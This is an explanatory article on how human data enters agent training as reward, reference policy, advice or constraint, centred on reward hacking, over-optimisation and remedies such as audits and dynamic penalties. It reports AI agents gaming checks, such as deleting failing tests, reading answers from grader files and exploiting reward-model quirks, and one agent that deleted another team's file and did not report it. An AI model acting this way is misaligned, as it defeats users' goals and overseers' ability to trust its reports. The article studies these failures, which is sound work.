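# Human data as reward, reference policy, advice or constraint in agent training

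## What roles can human data play in training an agent?

In machine learning, an agent is a program that chooses one action after another to reach a goal. It might control a robot that carries boxes, drive a car, or be a language model that writes and runs code. Developers train agents partly on data from people, including recordings of someone doing the task, judgments of the agent's attempts, and corrections that a supervisor makes while the agent acts. They can turn this data into a score for training to maximise, a model of human behaviour that the agent must stay close to, suggestions about which action to take, or limits that apply regardless of the score. This choice matters because agents trained to maximise a score often learn unintended ways to earn it, and because people will want to correct agents whose work they can no longer easily judge.

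### The training loop

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error from a numerical reward. At each step, the agent faces a situation, called the state, and takes an action. The environment then produces a new state and a reward. A warehouse robot's state is what its cameras and sensors register, and its actions are motor commands. A language model's state is the prompt plus the text so far, and its action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), though many methods treat the whole reply as one action.

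The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action a in each situation s, usually written π(a|s). Training changes this rule.

Good moves can pay off late (a robot that stops to recharge earns nothing for a while), so training aims at the return, the sum of rewards over a whole attempt:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. The value of a situation, V(s), is the average return the agent collects from there if it keeps to its policy. Q(s,a) is the average return if it takes action a first and follows the policy afterwards. The difference between them is the advantage:

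A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

*Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) describes an action's advantage as its gain over the average action in that situation. Suppose a robot at a junction collects 5 more points on average, and 7 when it turns left. Turning left has an advantage of 2, so a typical algorithm makes left turns at that junction more probable.

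The hard part is finding a reward. Cooking and conversation have no built-in score as a video game does. Designers therefore train on a proxy reward, a number they can compute, in place of the true reward, which is what they want. Lambert's textbook on the later stages of language-model training, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective". Reward hacking is behaviour that raises the proxy reward but fails to achieve the true goal. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists several cases, including agents that quit a game early to avoid losing points.

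Comparing two policies takes one more quantity, the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence. For a policy π and a reference policy π₀, in situation s, it is

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σₐ π(a|s) · ln( π(a|s) / π₀(a|s) )

The divergence of π from π₀ is the average, weighted by π's probabilities, of the logarithm of the ratio of each action's probability under π to its probability under π₀. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Two identical policies have a divergence of zero. A policy that always picks heads has a divergence of ln 2, about 0.69 nats, from a fair coin. Reversing the order makes the divergence infinite, because the fair coin comes up tails half the time and the always-heads policy never picks tails.

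### Four points of entry

The four roles differ in where human data enters this loop.

In the critic role, human data provides the reward. Developers turn people's judgements or demonstrations into a score, commonly through a reward model (a network that predicts how people would rate an output), and train the agent to maximise that score.

Human data can serve as a prior in the form of a reference policy. Developers build this policy, often by training it to imitate people, then freeze it and penalise the agent for departing from it. The penalty is usually based on the KL divergence between the two policies. The reference policy models how people tend to act but does not measure how good the outcomes are.

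Human data can serve as advice when the agent is choosing an action. A person, or a model of one, suggests an action for the agent's current situation. The agent may or may not take it, and the reward still determines which behaviors training reinforces.

Human data used as a constraint limits which policies are acceptable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu et al., 2024) gives the standard form as maximising the expected return while keeping the expected total of some cost c at or below a threshold ε. A hard constraint sets ε to the lowest achievable cost, in practice usually zero, so every run has to comply. A soft constraint sets ε higher, so a policy can be acceptable even if a few runs have very high costs, such as injured pedestrians, as long as the average stays within the threshold.

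The critic role for human data concerns the learned reward, but "critic" has a second meaning in this field. In actor-critic algorithms, the actor is the policy and the critic is a learned value function, an estimate of V or Q that helps to compute advantages. This critic predicts how much more reward will follow, wherever the rewards come from, so it need not involve human data. The generic algorithm in the survey by Kaufmann and colleagues keeps separate parameters for the policy, the critic and the learned reward, and updates each in its own step.

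### One demonstration, four uses

No role is tied to a particular kind of data. Suppose a person driving a warehouse robot by remote control from the loading dock to a shelf steers it around a patch of floor instead of across it.

*SQIL* (2019) offers the simplest way to turn this recording into a reward. The agent gets +1 whenever it takes the demonstrated action in a demonstrated situation and 0 for everything else, and ordinary reinforcement learning trains it on these rewards. Inverse reinforcement learning is more complex. It infers a reward function under which the person's route would be the best one, then trains the agent to maximise that reward.

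Turning human data into a reference policy requires behavioural cloning, a form of supervised learning that trains a network to predict the person's action from the situation. Zhang and colleagues describe a quadrotor that learned to follow forest trails this way, using footage from cameras mounted on a hiker and the directions the hiker walked. A clone of the warehouse operator can then serve as the reference policy π₀.

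*BREAD* (2025), a method for training language models on reasoning problems, uses recorded solutions as advice. The model first tries a problem several times unaided. If every attempt fails, the algorithm appends the first half of an expert's worked solution as a hint and samples again. It lengthens the hint if all the new attempts fail, shortens it if they all succeed, and trains on the batch once the results are mixed. A robot's trainer could do much the same by driving the first half of a route and then letting the robot drive the rest.

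Liu and colleagues use a small grid world to show how human data can serve as a constraint. The learner plans the shortest path to the goal, which runs straight across. The expert takes a different path, so the algorithm marks a region the expert never visited as forbidden and plans again, repeating this until the two paths match. In the warehouse, this method makes the patch of floor off limits.

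These results have different effects if, for example, the floor was merely wet that morning. The reward then gives points for a pointless detour, the clone reproduces the detour, and the inferred constraint rules out a good route for every later task. The recording alone isn't enough to tell which interpretation is right. Liu and colleagues point out that various combinations of reward and constraint explain the same demonstrations, and that algorithms for inferring constraints avoid this ambiguity by assuming that the reward is known.

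Spoken feedback can also play several roles. The survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) compares algorithms that treat a trainer's "right" or "wrong" as a label on the policy, as a reward, or as an advantage. In a related method, the trainer blocks catastrophic actions, and the blocked cases train a filter that stops similar actions later. The survey also reports an experiment with simulated feedback in which convergence depended critically on whether the feedback was of the kind the algorithm assumed. Anyone choosing a role for feedback is therefore partly guessing what the trainer meant.

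Language-model developers have tended to follow convention in deciding what role human data plays. Lambert describes a process that starts with supervised fine-tuning on example answers, which shapes the policy directly. Preference fine-tuning comes next and often uses a reward model. A further stage applies reinforcement learning to tasks with checkable answers.

Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, broke with the convention by using the same demonstrations twice. They first fine-tuned a small language model on 4,000 demonstrations. They then trained a classifier to tell the demonstrations from the model's own replies using a few named features, such as helpfulness and length, and used its score as a reward, with a KL penalty towards a fixed reference policy. Excluding ties, an automated judge preferred the fine-tuned model to the original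 in 79.0% of comparisons. Adding the reward stage raised this to 85.8%, while the reward stage alone reached 72.1%. The reward therefore improved on fine-tuning when added to it, but did worse when it replaced it. Because GPT-5.1 wrote the demonstrations, these results are evidence about the roles that demonstrations can play, not about the quality of human data.

Imitation and reward also overlap in theory. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) shows that, under standard assumptions, supervised fine-tuning implicitly learns a token-level reward that would explain the expert's choices. A developer can recover that reward from the imitator and optimise it. The prior and critic roles may therefore draw on the same information, and they differ in how training uses it.

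### How existing taxonomies divide the ground

Earlier work classifies human input mostly by kind. Kaufmann and colleagues use six attributes, such as whether a person rates one attempt or compares several, and whether the feedback is deliberate. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) uses nine dimensions and assumes that the feedback goes to a reward model. Both schemes describe the data well, but they either leave its role in training open or fix it in advance.

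Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement learning with human advice*, come closer to a division by role. They describe advice as entering at the reward function, the value function, the policy or the decision. Changing the reward or value function fits the critic role, biasing the decision fits the advisor role, and shaping the policy falls somewhere between advisor and prior. They list constraints as one type of general advice, not as a separate stage. They also reserve "advice" for teaching that doesn't involve performing the task, which would rule out a demonstration used as a hint. Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2020), in *A Conceptual Framework for Externally-influenced Agents*, use a coarser division with three points of entry: the reward update, the agent's internal processing, and action selection.

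*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020), by contrast, puts all human input in the critic role. It models any input as a choice from a set of options, where the probability of a choice is proportional to exp(β × reward) and β measures how reliably the person picks the best option. A demonstration is a choice among all the routes the person could have taken. Pressing the off switch is a choice between the robot halting where it stood and the robot carrying on. This lets a robot learn from a shutdown instead of just stopping. But it also means that other evidence about the reward can outweigh the shutdown, whereas an off switch in the constraint role works regardless of what the robot has inferred.

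### Three tests

Three questions decide how much the choice of role matters in practice.

Resistance to exploitation means that an agent cannot satisfy what people supplied while defeating their purpose, even when it optimises hard. The familiar example is an agent exploiting errors in a reward model, but the concern applies to every role. A reference policy may leave room for harmful behaviour, and a constraint may have a loophole.

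Generalisation means coping with situations that the human data never covered, such as a warehouse with a different layout. It can fail when an agent is trained with hints. *When All Rollouts Fail* (2026) warns that a model may learn to continue from points an expert led it to without learning to reach them by itself.

Preservation of oversight means that people can still notice an agent's mistakes, correct them and stop the agent as it grows more capable. Judging an agent's work takes less skill than doing it. In their 2021 survey, Zhang and colleagues compare the human trainer to a sports coach, who can improve an athlete without matching the athlete's performance. But people's ability to judge is also limited. For example, a supervisor who cannot follow a million-line program cannot tell which edit to it was bad.

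A role can meet one of these criteria but not another. For example, a robot that only repeats recorded routes is hard to exploit, but it can't find its way around a new building.

### A three-action example

In a toy numerical example, an agent faces a single situation, takes one of three actions, and stops, so the return equals the reward for that action.

| Action | Probability under the reference policy | Proxy reward | True reward |
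|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.0999 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 0.0001 | 10 | −10 |

For a coding agent, A might be a passable bug fix, B a careful one, and C deleting the tests that the program fails. The proxy is accurate for A and B but badly wrong for C, which people choose only about once in ten thousand times.

The true value of the reference policy is the average of the true rewards, weighted by its probabilities:

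0.9 × 1 + 0.0999 × 2 + 0.0001 × (−10) = 1.0988, or about 1.10

An agent that maximises only the proxy reward always picks C, because C's proxy reward is 10 and the other options' are 1 and 2. C's true reward is −10.

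## What happens when an agent is trained against a learned reward?

The three-action example took its proxy rewards as given. In the critic role, they come from people, usually through a reward model fitted to people's choices between pairs of outputs. The reference policy takes action C about once in ten thousand tries, so people rarely judge it. The reward model's score for C is therefore little more than a guess, which explains how it could be inflated.

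### From human choices to a score

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure for language models. Developers first fine-tune a model on example answers. The model then writes two replies to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. Thousands of these choices make up the training data. For a robot, the pair could be two video clips of it attempting the same task.

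A choice isn't a score, so developers need a formula that links them. Nearly all use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assigns each reply y to a prompt x a number r(x,y), and makes the probability of a choice depend on the gap between the two numbers:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two replies with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 point raises the higher-scoring reply's chance to 73%, and a lead of 3 points raises it to 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding 100 to every score doesn't change these chances. The scores therefore rank replies but don't show whether any of them is good enough.

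The reward model is typically a language model whose last layer produces a single number instead of a next token. Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible under the model by minimising the average of −ln σ(r(x,y⁺) − r(x,y⁻)), where y⁺ is the reply the person preferred and y⁻ the one they rejected. A pair adds 0.05 to this loss if the model scores the preferred reply 3 points higher than the rejected one, and 3.05 if it scores it 3 points lower.

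Developers then freeze the reward model and train the policy against it. In a common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the policy writes a group of replies to each prompt, and the reward model scores them. A reply's advantage is its score minus the group's average. The update makes replies with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable. Most developers also subtract a KL penalty to keep the policy close to a reference policy, so human data also acts as a prior. The score usually covers a whole reply or attempt, though some methods have a judge approve each step instead.

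This last stage scales because people take no part in it. In a typical experiment in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026), 200 training steps used about 100,000 scored replies, more than any panel of psychologists could have read.

### Judging what one cannot do

The main argument for the critic role is that judging takes less skill than doing, so an agent can surpass the people who train it. Imitation pulls a policy towards people's typical performance, whereas training against a reward can keep improving it as long as their judgements stay accurate. In the three-action example, the reference policy earns 1.10 on average. An agent that always took B would earn 2, although people take B only a tenth of the time.

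Ono and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 3 billion parameters on human-written summaries, and an automated judge preferred its summaries to the human ones in 35.6% of comparisons. After ordinary reinforcement learning against a learned reward, the figure was 89.9%. The same judge had supplied the preference labels, so the policy outperformed the human writers by the standard it was trained on. These results don't show whether human readers would agree.

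Learned rewards also suit tasks where nobody can fully write down what makes a good answer. Baldo and colleagues make this case for counselling and fiction, where no program can check the answer and a written rubric rewards only what its writers thought to include. They also cite evidence that psychiatrists agree poorly when rating chatbot replies, even with a shared rubric. This evidence weakens the case for rubrics, but it should also lower expectations of a reward model fitted to psychologists' preferences.

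### Over-optimisation

Training over-optimises when the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward falls. The three-action example shows how this happens if the agent optimises gradually. In best-of-n sampling, the reference policy proposes n actions and the agent chooses the one with the highest proxy reward. Raising n optimises the proxy reward more strongly.

| Candidates (n) | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
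|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 16 | 1.83 | 1.80 |
| 64 | 2.05 | 1.92 |
| 1,000 | 2.76 | 0.86 |
| 10,000 | 7.06 | −5.59 |

With up to a few dozen candidates, selection mostly replaces A with B, and both rewards rise. Beyond that, B is almost always among the candidates already, so more sampling can change the selection only by finding C. Someone watching only the proxy would see steady progress throughout. More labels help slowly, because even 10,000 comparisons would include C only about twice.

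Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this curve in language models. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, instead of people, to label 100,000 pairs of replies. They then trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels, optimised policies against the proxies, and scored the results with the gold model.

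They expressed the gold reward R as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one:

Best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

The constant α controls the initial rise in reward, and β controls the later decline. For best-of-n, reward peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). Halving β would therefore double both the distance the policy can move before reward starts to fall and the gain at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with up to 1,000 candidates, about 6 nats from the initial policy, and it then predicted results for 60,000 candidates, about 10 nats away.

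Their explanation separates two kinds of error. The first occurs when the proxy equals the true reward plus independent, well-behaved noise. Selecting for high proxy scores then partly selects replies whose noise happens to be high. If the noise varies as much as the true reward, each point gained on the proxy adds only half a point of true reward on average, but this kind of error never makes the true reward fall. The true reward can fall only when the policy reaches replies unlike those in the reward model's training data, where the learned pattern no longer holds. For example, a reward model might learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, and then give its top scores to absurdly long answers.

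Larger proxy models and more data both reduced the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies hardly beat chance. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence, so the larger policy did not over-optimise more. Gao and colleagues warned that these trends might not hold once policies become capable of deliberately manipulating the proxy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model, so these methods over-optimise too.

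The gold-model design leaves out errors in the human labels. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand trained on human feedback that learned to look as if it was grasping a ball without actually grasping it. A reward model that perfectly predicted the human ratings would have rewarded this behavior too. Training can also make policies better at misleading people.

How much would more human data buy? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a ceiling on the gain in true reward:

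gain ≤ s · √( 2 · min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } )

Here s is the spread of true rewards across replies, K is the permitted KL divergence from the reference policy, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the fraction of possible replies that suit a given prompt. The derivation treats the replies' true rewards as independent draws from a bell curve. The best of m draws exceeds the average by roughly s√(2 ln m), which grows very slowly with m. Comparisons can only identify the best of the replies that people have compared, so the limit they place on the gain also grows very slowly with M.

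To test this, Aouad and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter gold model label between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M). They trained proxies on the labels and recorded the highest gold reward each could deliver on new prompts. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation, a curve in ln M explained 99.0%, and a curve proportional to M explained 57.1%. The evidence for slow growth is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exact √(ln M) law. If the gain is proportional to √(ln M), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only about 40%.

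### What policies learn to exploit

Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter language model on two tasks, counselling and fiction. The counselling reward model was trained on clinical psychologists' preferences, and the fiction reward model on readers' preferences between stories. In both tasks, the reward model's score kept climbing while performance on an outside benchmark rose and then fell. The policy dropped from a peak of 3.69 to a final 3.37 on the counselling benchmark, and from a peak of 58.9 to 54.8 on the fiction benchmark.

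The exploits were often banal. The share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%, and nearly every story came to contain the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. A psychologist comparing two replies has no reason to mark one down for opening with "Okay", because the habit is a fault only when repeated across thousands of conversations, which a pairwise comparison never shows. Baldo and colleagues let the policy continue its own conversations for up to four turns, so that the reward model's input included the earlier replies, but the benchmark score still declined.

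Ono and colleagues explain the damage one update at a time. They argue that the sign of each reply's advantage matters most, because it decides whether training encourages the reply. Suppose that four replies have true scores of 1, 2, 3 and 0, and that the reward model scores the first three correctly but gives the last one 6. The true advantages are −0.5, +0.5, +1.5 and −1.5, but the estimated ones are −2, −1, 0 and +3. Training now encourages the worst reply. It also discourages the second, which was better than average, because the inflated score raised the group's average. As the policies that Ono and colleagues trained moved away from the starting model, the reward model's accuracy on the policies' own replies dropped towards 50%, which is chance level.

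Commercial agents also cheat, at widely varying rates. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a security company's public record of safety tests, lists the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. In early December 2026 the figure was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash reached 62.8%. In one case Faisal describes, an agent that had to free space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, then finished without reporting it.

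A low rate of cheating on one set of tasks may not carry over to another. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) audited 22 models on cybersecurity challenges and found cheating in 37.1% of the passes. Models looked up published solutions or read the answer from the testing system's files. The strictest instructions against cheating cut the rate from 33.0% to 8.5% across models, but four models cheated more when told not to. Misunderstanding what users want is unlikely to be the cause, since the evaluation organisation METR reports in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that models which exploited its scoring code could also recognise that users wouldn't want this.

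Cheating can also spread among agents without any further training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated at the outset. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated, and 34% cheated even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat.

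These rates describe finished products, so they don't show which part of training produced the behaviour. Çağatan and Zhao (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* that companies' private training recipes make the effect of reward optimisation impossible to isolate, so they trained open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on small grid worlds. Each world had a visible reward and a hidden measure of what the designer wanted. Reinforcement learning raised the visible reward but did not improve the hidden measure, and sometimes lowered it. The models settled on behaviour that earned points early and never found the safer routes. The prompts did not state the goal, which makes the test harsher than most real assignments, where the user tells the agent what to do.

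### When an automatic check accepts wrong answers

Developers increasingly train agents on rewards from a verifier, a program that compares an answer with a known solution or runs code against tests. This avoids the errors of a model of human preferences. But a verifier is still a proxy for correctness, because code can pass every test and fail on inputs the tests omit. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyses how such errors affect training.

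A verifier can accept a correct answer, accept a wrong one (a hack), or reject the answer. If it accepts answers with probability p, and a fraction q of the accepted answers are hacks, the agent is correct with probability p(1 − q). Training raises p, but the reward doesn't depend on q. If p rises from 50% to 80% while q rises from 30% to 70%, the reward increases by more than half, yet correct answers fall from 35% to 24%.

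Moya and colleagues work out when the hacked share grows. For each group of answers, let v be the direction in which to change the policy's parameters to raise the logarithm of that group's probability fastest. Under idealised training in infinitely small steps, the odds of a hack against a correct answer grow whenever

(v_H − v_G) · (v_G − v_N) + q‖v_H − v_G‖² > 0

The right-hand term is the hack bias. Hacks contribute to the reward in proportion to their share of accepted answers, so training favours them more strongly as they become more common. This term is never negative, and it grows with q, other things being equal. The left-hand term is leakage from correctness to hacking. It is positive when the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct answers. For example, a coding agent might learn from its successes to attend closely to the tests, and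 that skill could help it even more to write code that satisfies only the tests. Leakage can also be negative, and if it is negative enough, it stops the hacked share from growing.

Whether training improves correctness therefore depends on the starting point. Moya and colleagues varied the initial hacked share in small simulated problems. At 10%, reward and correctness rose together. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the start.

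Moya and colleagues prove that training logs alone are not enough to detect reward hacking, even if they contain every prompt, answer, verdict, probability and gradient. The same verifier could give identical verdicts in two worlds, one where every accepted answer is correct and one where some are hacks. Training would then unfold in the same way and leave the same logs in both. An alarm based on those logs would go off equally often in each world, so its detection rate would equal its false-alarm rate.

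For the same reason, no repair is guaranteed to work. Knowing that hacks exist doesn't show which answers are hacks, because swapping the labels "correct" and "hack" among accepted answers leaves the records unchanged. Any adjustment that reduces hacks under one labelling reduces correct answers under the swapped one. More logging or a KL penalty can't help, since neither adds information about which answers are correct.

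This impossibility result assumes that the verifier never changes, that it never rejects a correct answer, and that no one has any information about correctness apart from its verdicts. It also rules out only guarantees that hold for every way of dividing the accepted answers into right and wrong. Developers usually know more than the verdicts. For example, a programmer can tell that code returning the expected test outputs from a list is a hack, because they know what the code was for. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that a language model reading such code was highly effective at spotting clear cases, while extra hidden tests added little. The model uses knowledge beyond the verifier's verdicts, so its success is compatible with the proof.

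The two-worlds argument seems to extend to a frozen reward model, although Moya and colleagues prove it only for pass-or-fail verdicts. The human comparisons used to train a reward model do provide some independent evidence, but they concern the old policy's outputs.

An auditor who knows the right answer supplies the missing information by labeling some of the accepted answers as correct or as hacks. The algorithm then computes the parameter change that would make the labeled hacks less probable. Applied directly, this change could also suppress correct answers that resemble the hacks, so Moya and colleagues remove the part of it that would alter how fast acceptance grows. Since accepted answers are either correct or hacks, any probability that the correction takes from hacks then goes to correct answers.

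They tested the method on a language model with half a billion parameters that had to replace a string of digits according to rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint that ended correctly but was otherwise wrong. After ordinary GRPO training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to new prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. Auditing every accepted answer raised the share of correct answers to 97.2%, and auditing a random quarter of them raised it to 95.2%.

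The quarter-audit result is encouraging because the formal guarantee requires audits to cover every hack the policy produces. But the case was easy, because there was one obvious way to cheat, which a sample of audits was enough to reveal, and the auditor was never wrong. A coding agent may have hundreds of rare exploits, some of which an expert would need hours to recognise.

### Ensembles, fresh labels and penalties

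An older remedy trains several reward models and treats disagreement among them as a warning. One model may overrate action C by accident while another does not. If the policy's reward is, for example, the lowest of the scores, the policy then gains little from C. Ono and colleagues' review of this work is mixed. Coste and colleagues found in 2024 that ensembles reduced reward hacking in the gold-model setting. Eisenstein and colleagues found that policies still exploit errors shared by every model in the ensemble. Models trained on the same comparisons are likely to share many errors.

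Ono and colleagues propose SignCert-PO, a method that uses a single reward model. For each reply, it calculates the certified radius, Δ, which is how far the reward model's last layer would have to change before the reply's advantage switched sign. It then multiplies the advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε is the amount of error to guard against. A reply keeps nearly all its influence when Δ is much larger than ε. If Δ is smaller than ε, the multiplier is negative, so the update reverses the direction given by the original advantage.

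The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which an automated judge preferred the policy's reply over a reference answer, for summaries and for general instructions.

| Training | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 15.7 | 27.3 | 37.8 | 47.9 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 21.0 | 66.9 | 26.9 | 42.3 |
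| Three-model ensemble | 6.1 | 59.6 | 38.3 | 46.9 |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0 | 66.0 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

On general instructions, plain reinforcement learning left both models worse than before. The ensemble recovered most of that loss but did worse than plain reinforcement learning on summaries. Its reward models were smaller, to keep the total size comparable, but using larger ones did not improve its worst result, the 6.1%. SignCert-PO helped most where the reward model was weak. It did not help the 1.5-billion-parameter summariser, where a rival method reached 78.3%, and it did not prevent a collapse when the KL penalty was very small. Ono and colleagues tuned every method's settings with the same judge that scored the results. A developer without access to the true reward would have to choose those settings another way.

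Another remedy is to collect new judgements as the policy changes, so that the reward model keeps up with it. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their own curve. Suppose that a policy travels a total distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the total gain is

k · (d/k) · (α − β ln(d/k)) = d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

Retraining in k stages therefore adds βd ln k. Four stages add 1.39βd, and sixteen add only twice as much. Retraining helps by postponing the decline that β describes, but losses to ordinary noise remain. Gao and colleagues predicted this but did not test it.

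Baldo and colleagues tried a version of retraining, using their counselling runs to build about 15,000 pairs that each set a good reply against one showing a known exploit. They added these to the original 30,000 or so pairs. Accuracy on held-out comparisons barely changed, from 78.48% to 78.61%, and a policy trained against the new reward model also improved and then declined, mostly through different exploits. This is strong evidence against relying on a single round of patching, but weaker evidence against continual human feedback, because no one judged the new pairs afresh. The preferred replies had to score in the top quarter under the old reward model, so any error that nobody had noticed could carry over to the new one.

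The proposed alternative, Dynalize, leaves the reward model unchanged and adjusts the reward during training. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent replies with their scores and looks for suspicious patterns that the reward model seems to reward. It can add one written penalty at a time. A smaller model checks every reply against the current list of penalties, and each match subtracts 0.5 points. Dynalize removes penalties that no longer match any replies.

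With Dynalize, the counselling policy peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.80, compared with 3.69 and 3.37 under the reward model alone. The fiction policy ended at 60.5 instead of 54.8. Policies trained with Dynalize got lower reward-model scores in both tasks, as one would expect if exploits usually account for part of the score. The language model that wrote the penalties also graded the main counselling benchmark, which could have favoured Dynalize, but a different grader, Kimi K3, gave a similar gap, 4.06 against 3.54.

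The penalties are still part of the reward, so a forbidden habit can increase the total reward if it raises the reward model's score by more than 0.5 points. The most common habits persisted at low rates until the end of training. Dynalize also works only after an exploit has appeared in several replies, and only if the penalty writer recognises it as a fault. If the penalty writer mistakes a habit for good counselling, training will keep rewarding it.

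## Does judging each action work better than judging outcomes?

Reward models usually score a finished reply or attempt, and the training algorithm then has to infer which actions earned the score. A person watching an agent can instead judge each action as it happens, for example by pressing one key for "good" and another for "bad". This removes much of the guesswork, provided the algorithm interprets the key presses as the person meant them. Treating "good" as a reward for the agent to collect, which is the obvious interpretation, works poorly.

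### Praise as a reward

*Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) uses the example of Fido, a dog whose owner wants him to reach the house by the path and keep off the flowerbed. Suppose the owner gives praise worth 0.5 points for each of four steps along the path, and a treat worth 1 point for entering the house, which ends the walk. From the door, two steps lead back across the flowerbed to the start, and the owner scolds Fido for each, which is worth −0.5 points.

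Going home earns Fido 3 points. But he can also turn back at the door, lose 1 point crossing the flowerbed, and earn 2 points on the path again. Each lap leaves him 1 point better off. A loop like this, which returns the learner to its starting point with a net gain, is called a positive reward cycle. If future rewards count in full, a learner that maximises reward never enters the house, however large the treat. Discounting solves the problem only if it is steep enough:

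| Discount factor γ | Value of going home | Value of circling forever |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.38 | 2.34 |
| 0.95 | 2.67 | 4.00 |
| 0.99 | 2.93 | 17.33 |
| 1 | 3 | unlimited |

Real trainers create these loops. Ho and colleagues asked 39 people to respond to single steps by virtual dogs in a similar garden, on a scale from −1 (a mild shock) to +1 (a few treats). The total for one six-step loop averaged +1.20 and was positive for 36 of the 39 people. Most participants (92%) also thought that a dog would rather have two scoldings followed by four praises than nothing, which implies that a reward-seeking dog would enjoy the loop. In a second experiment, 37 people trained a single dog that improved over several days. They praised correct steps less as the dog improved, but the loop's total still averaged +0.67 and was positive for 24 of the 37.

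In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), Ho, Cushman and colleagues had people teach algorithms that actually learned from them, and found the same strong tendency. People use praise to tell the learner that an action was correct, and expect the learner to work out the rest.

Knox and Stone measured the damage this causes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012). They took 19 reward models, each learned from one person's training of a simulated car that has to rock back and forth between two hills until it can climb one. With a discount factor (γ) of 1, the car never reached the top under any of the 19 models, the worst possible performance, yet it collected more predicted human reward than with γ = 0. Those people had trained a short-sighted learner, so Knox and Stone ran a second experiment in which 42 people trained an agent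 in a maze with γ already set. Success still fell as γ rose, and 35 of the 42 reward models contained a loop that the agent could repeat for reward.

The problem arises partly because reaching the goal ends the praise. If entering the house sent Fido back to the start, he would earn 3 points every five steps by going home and only 1 point every six steps by circling. *Framing reinforcement learning from human reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) reports that making simple tasks continue in this way let far-sighted agents learn successfully from human rewards, but that the problem returned when the algorithm updated nearby situations more often than distant ones. Agents in large environments can rarely update every situation evenly, so this fix may not extend far beyond small tasks.

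### Praise as a judgement of the action

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, had already proposed a way to avoid the loops. Their method, TAMER, trains a model Ĥ(s,a) to predict the trainer's feedback on action a in situation s. The agent then takes the action with the highest prediction:

choose the action a that maximises Ĥ(s,a)

TAMER never adds up future feedback, which amounts to setting γ to 0. At the door, Fido would compare a treat worth 1 with a scolding worth −0.5, and go in. The agent doesn't need to look ahead because a person who praises a step has already considered where it leads. People take a fraction of a second to react, so in fast tasks TAMER spreads the feedback from each key press over the actions just before it.

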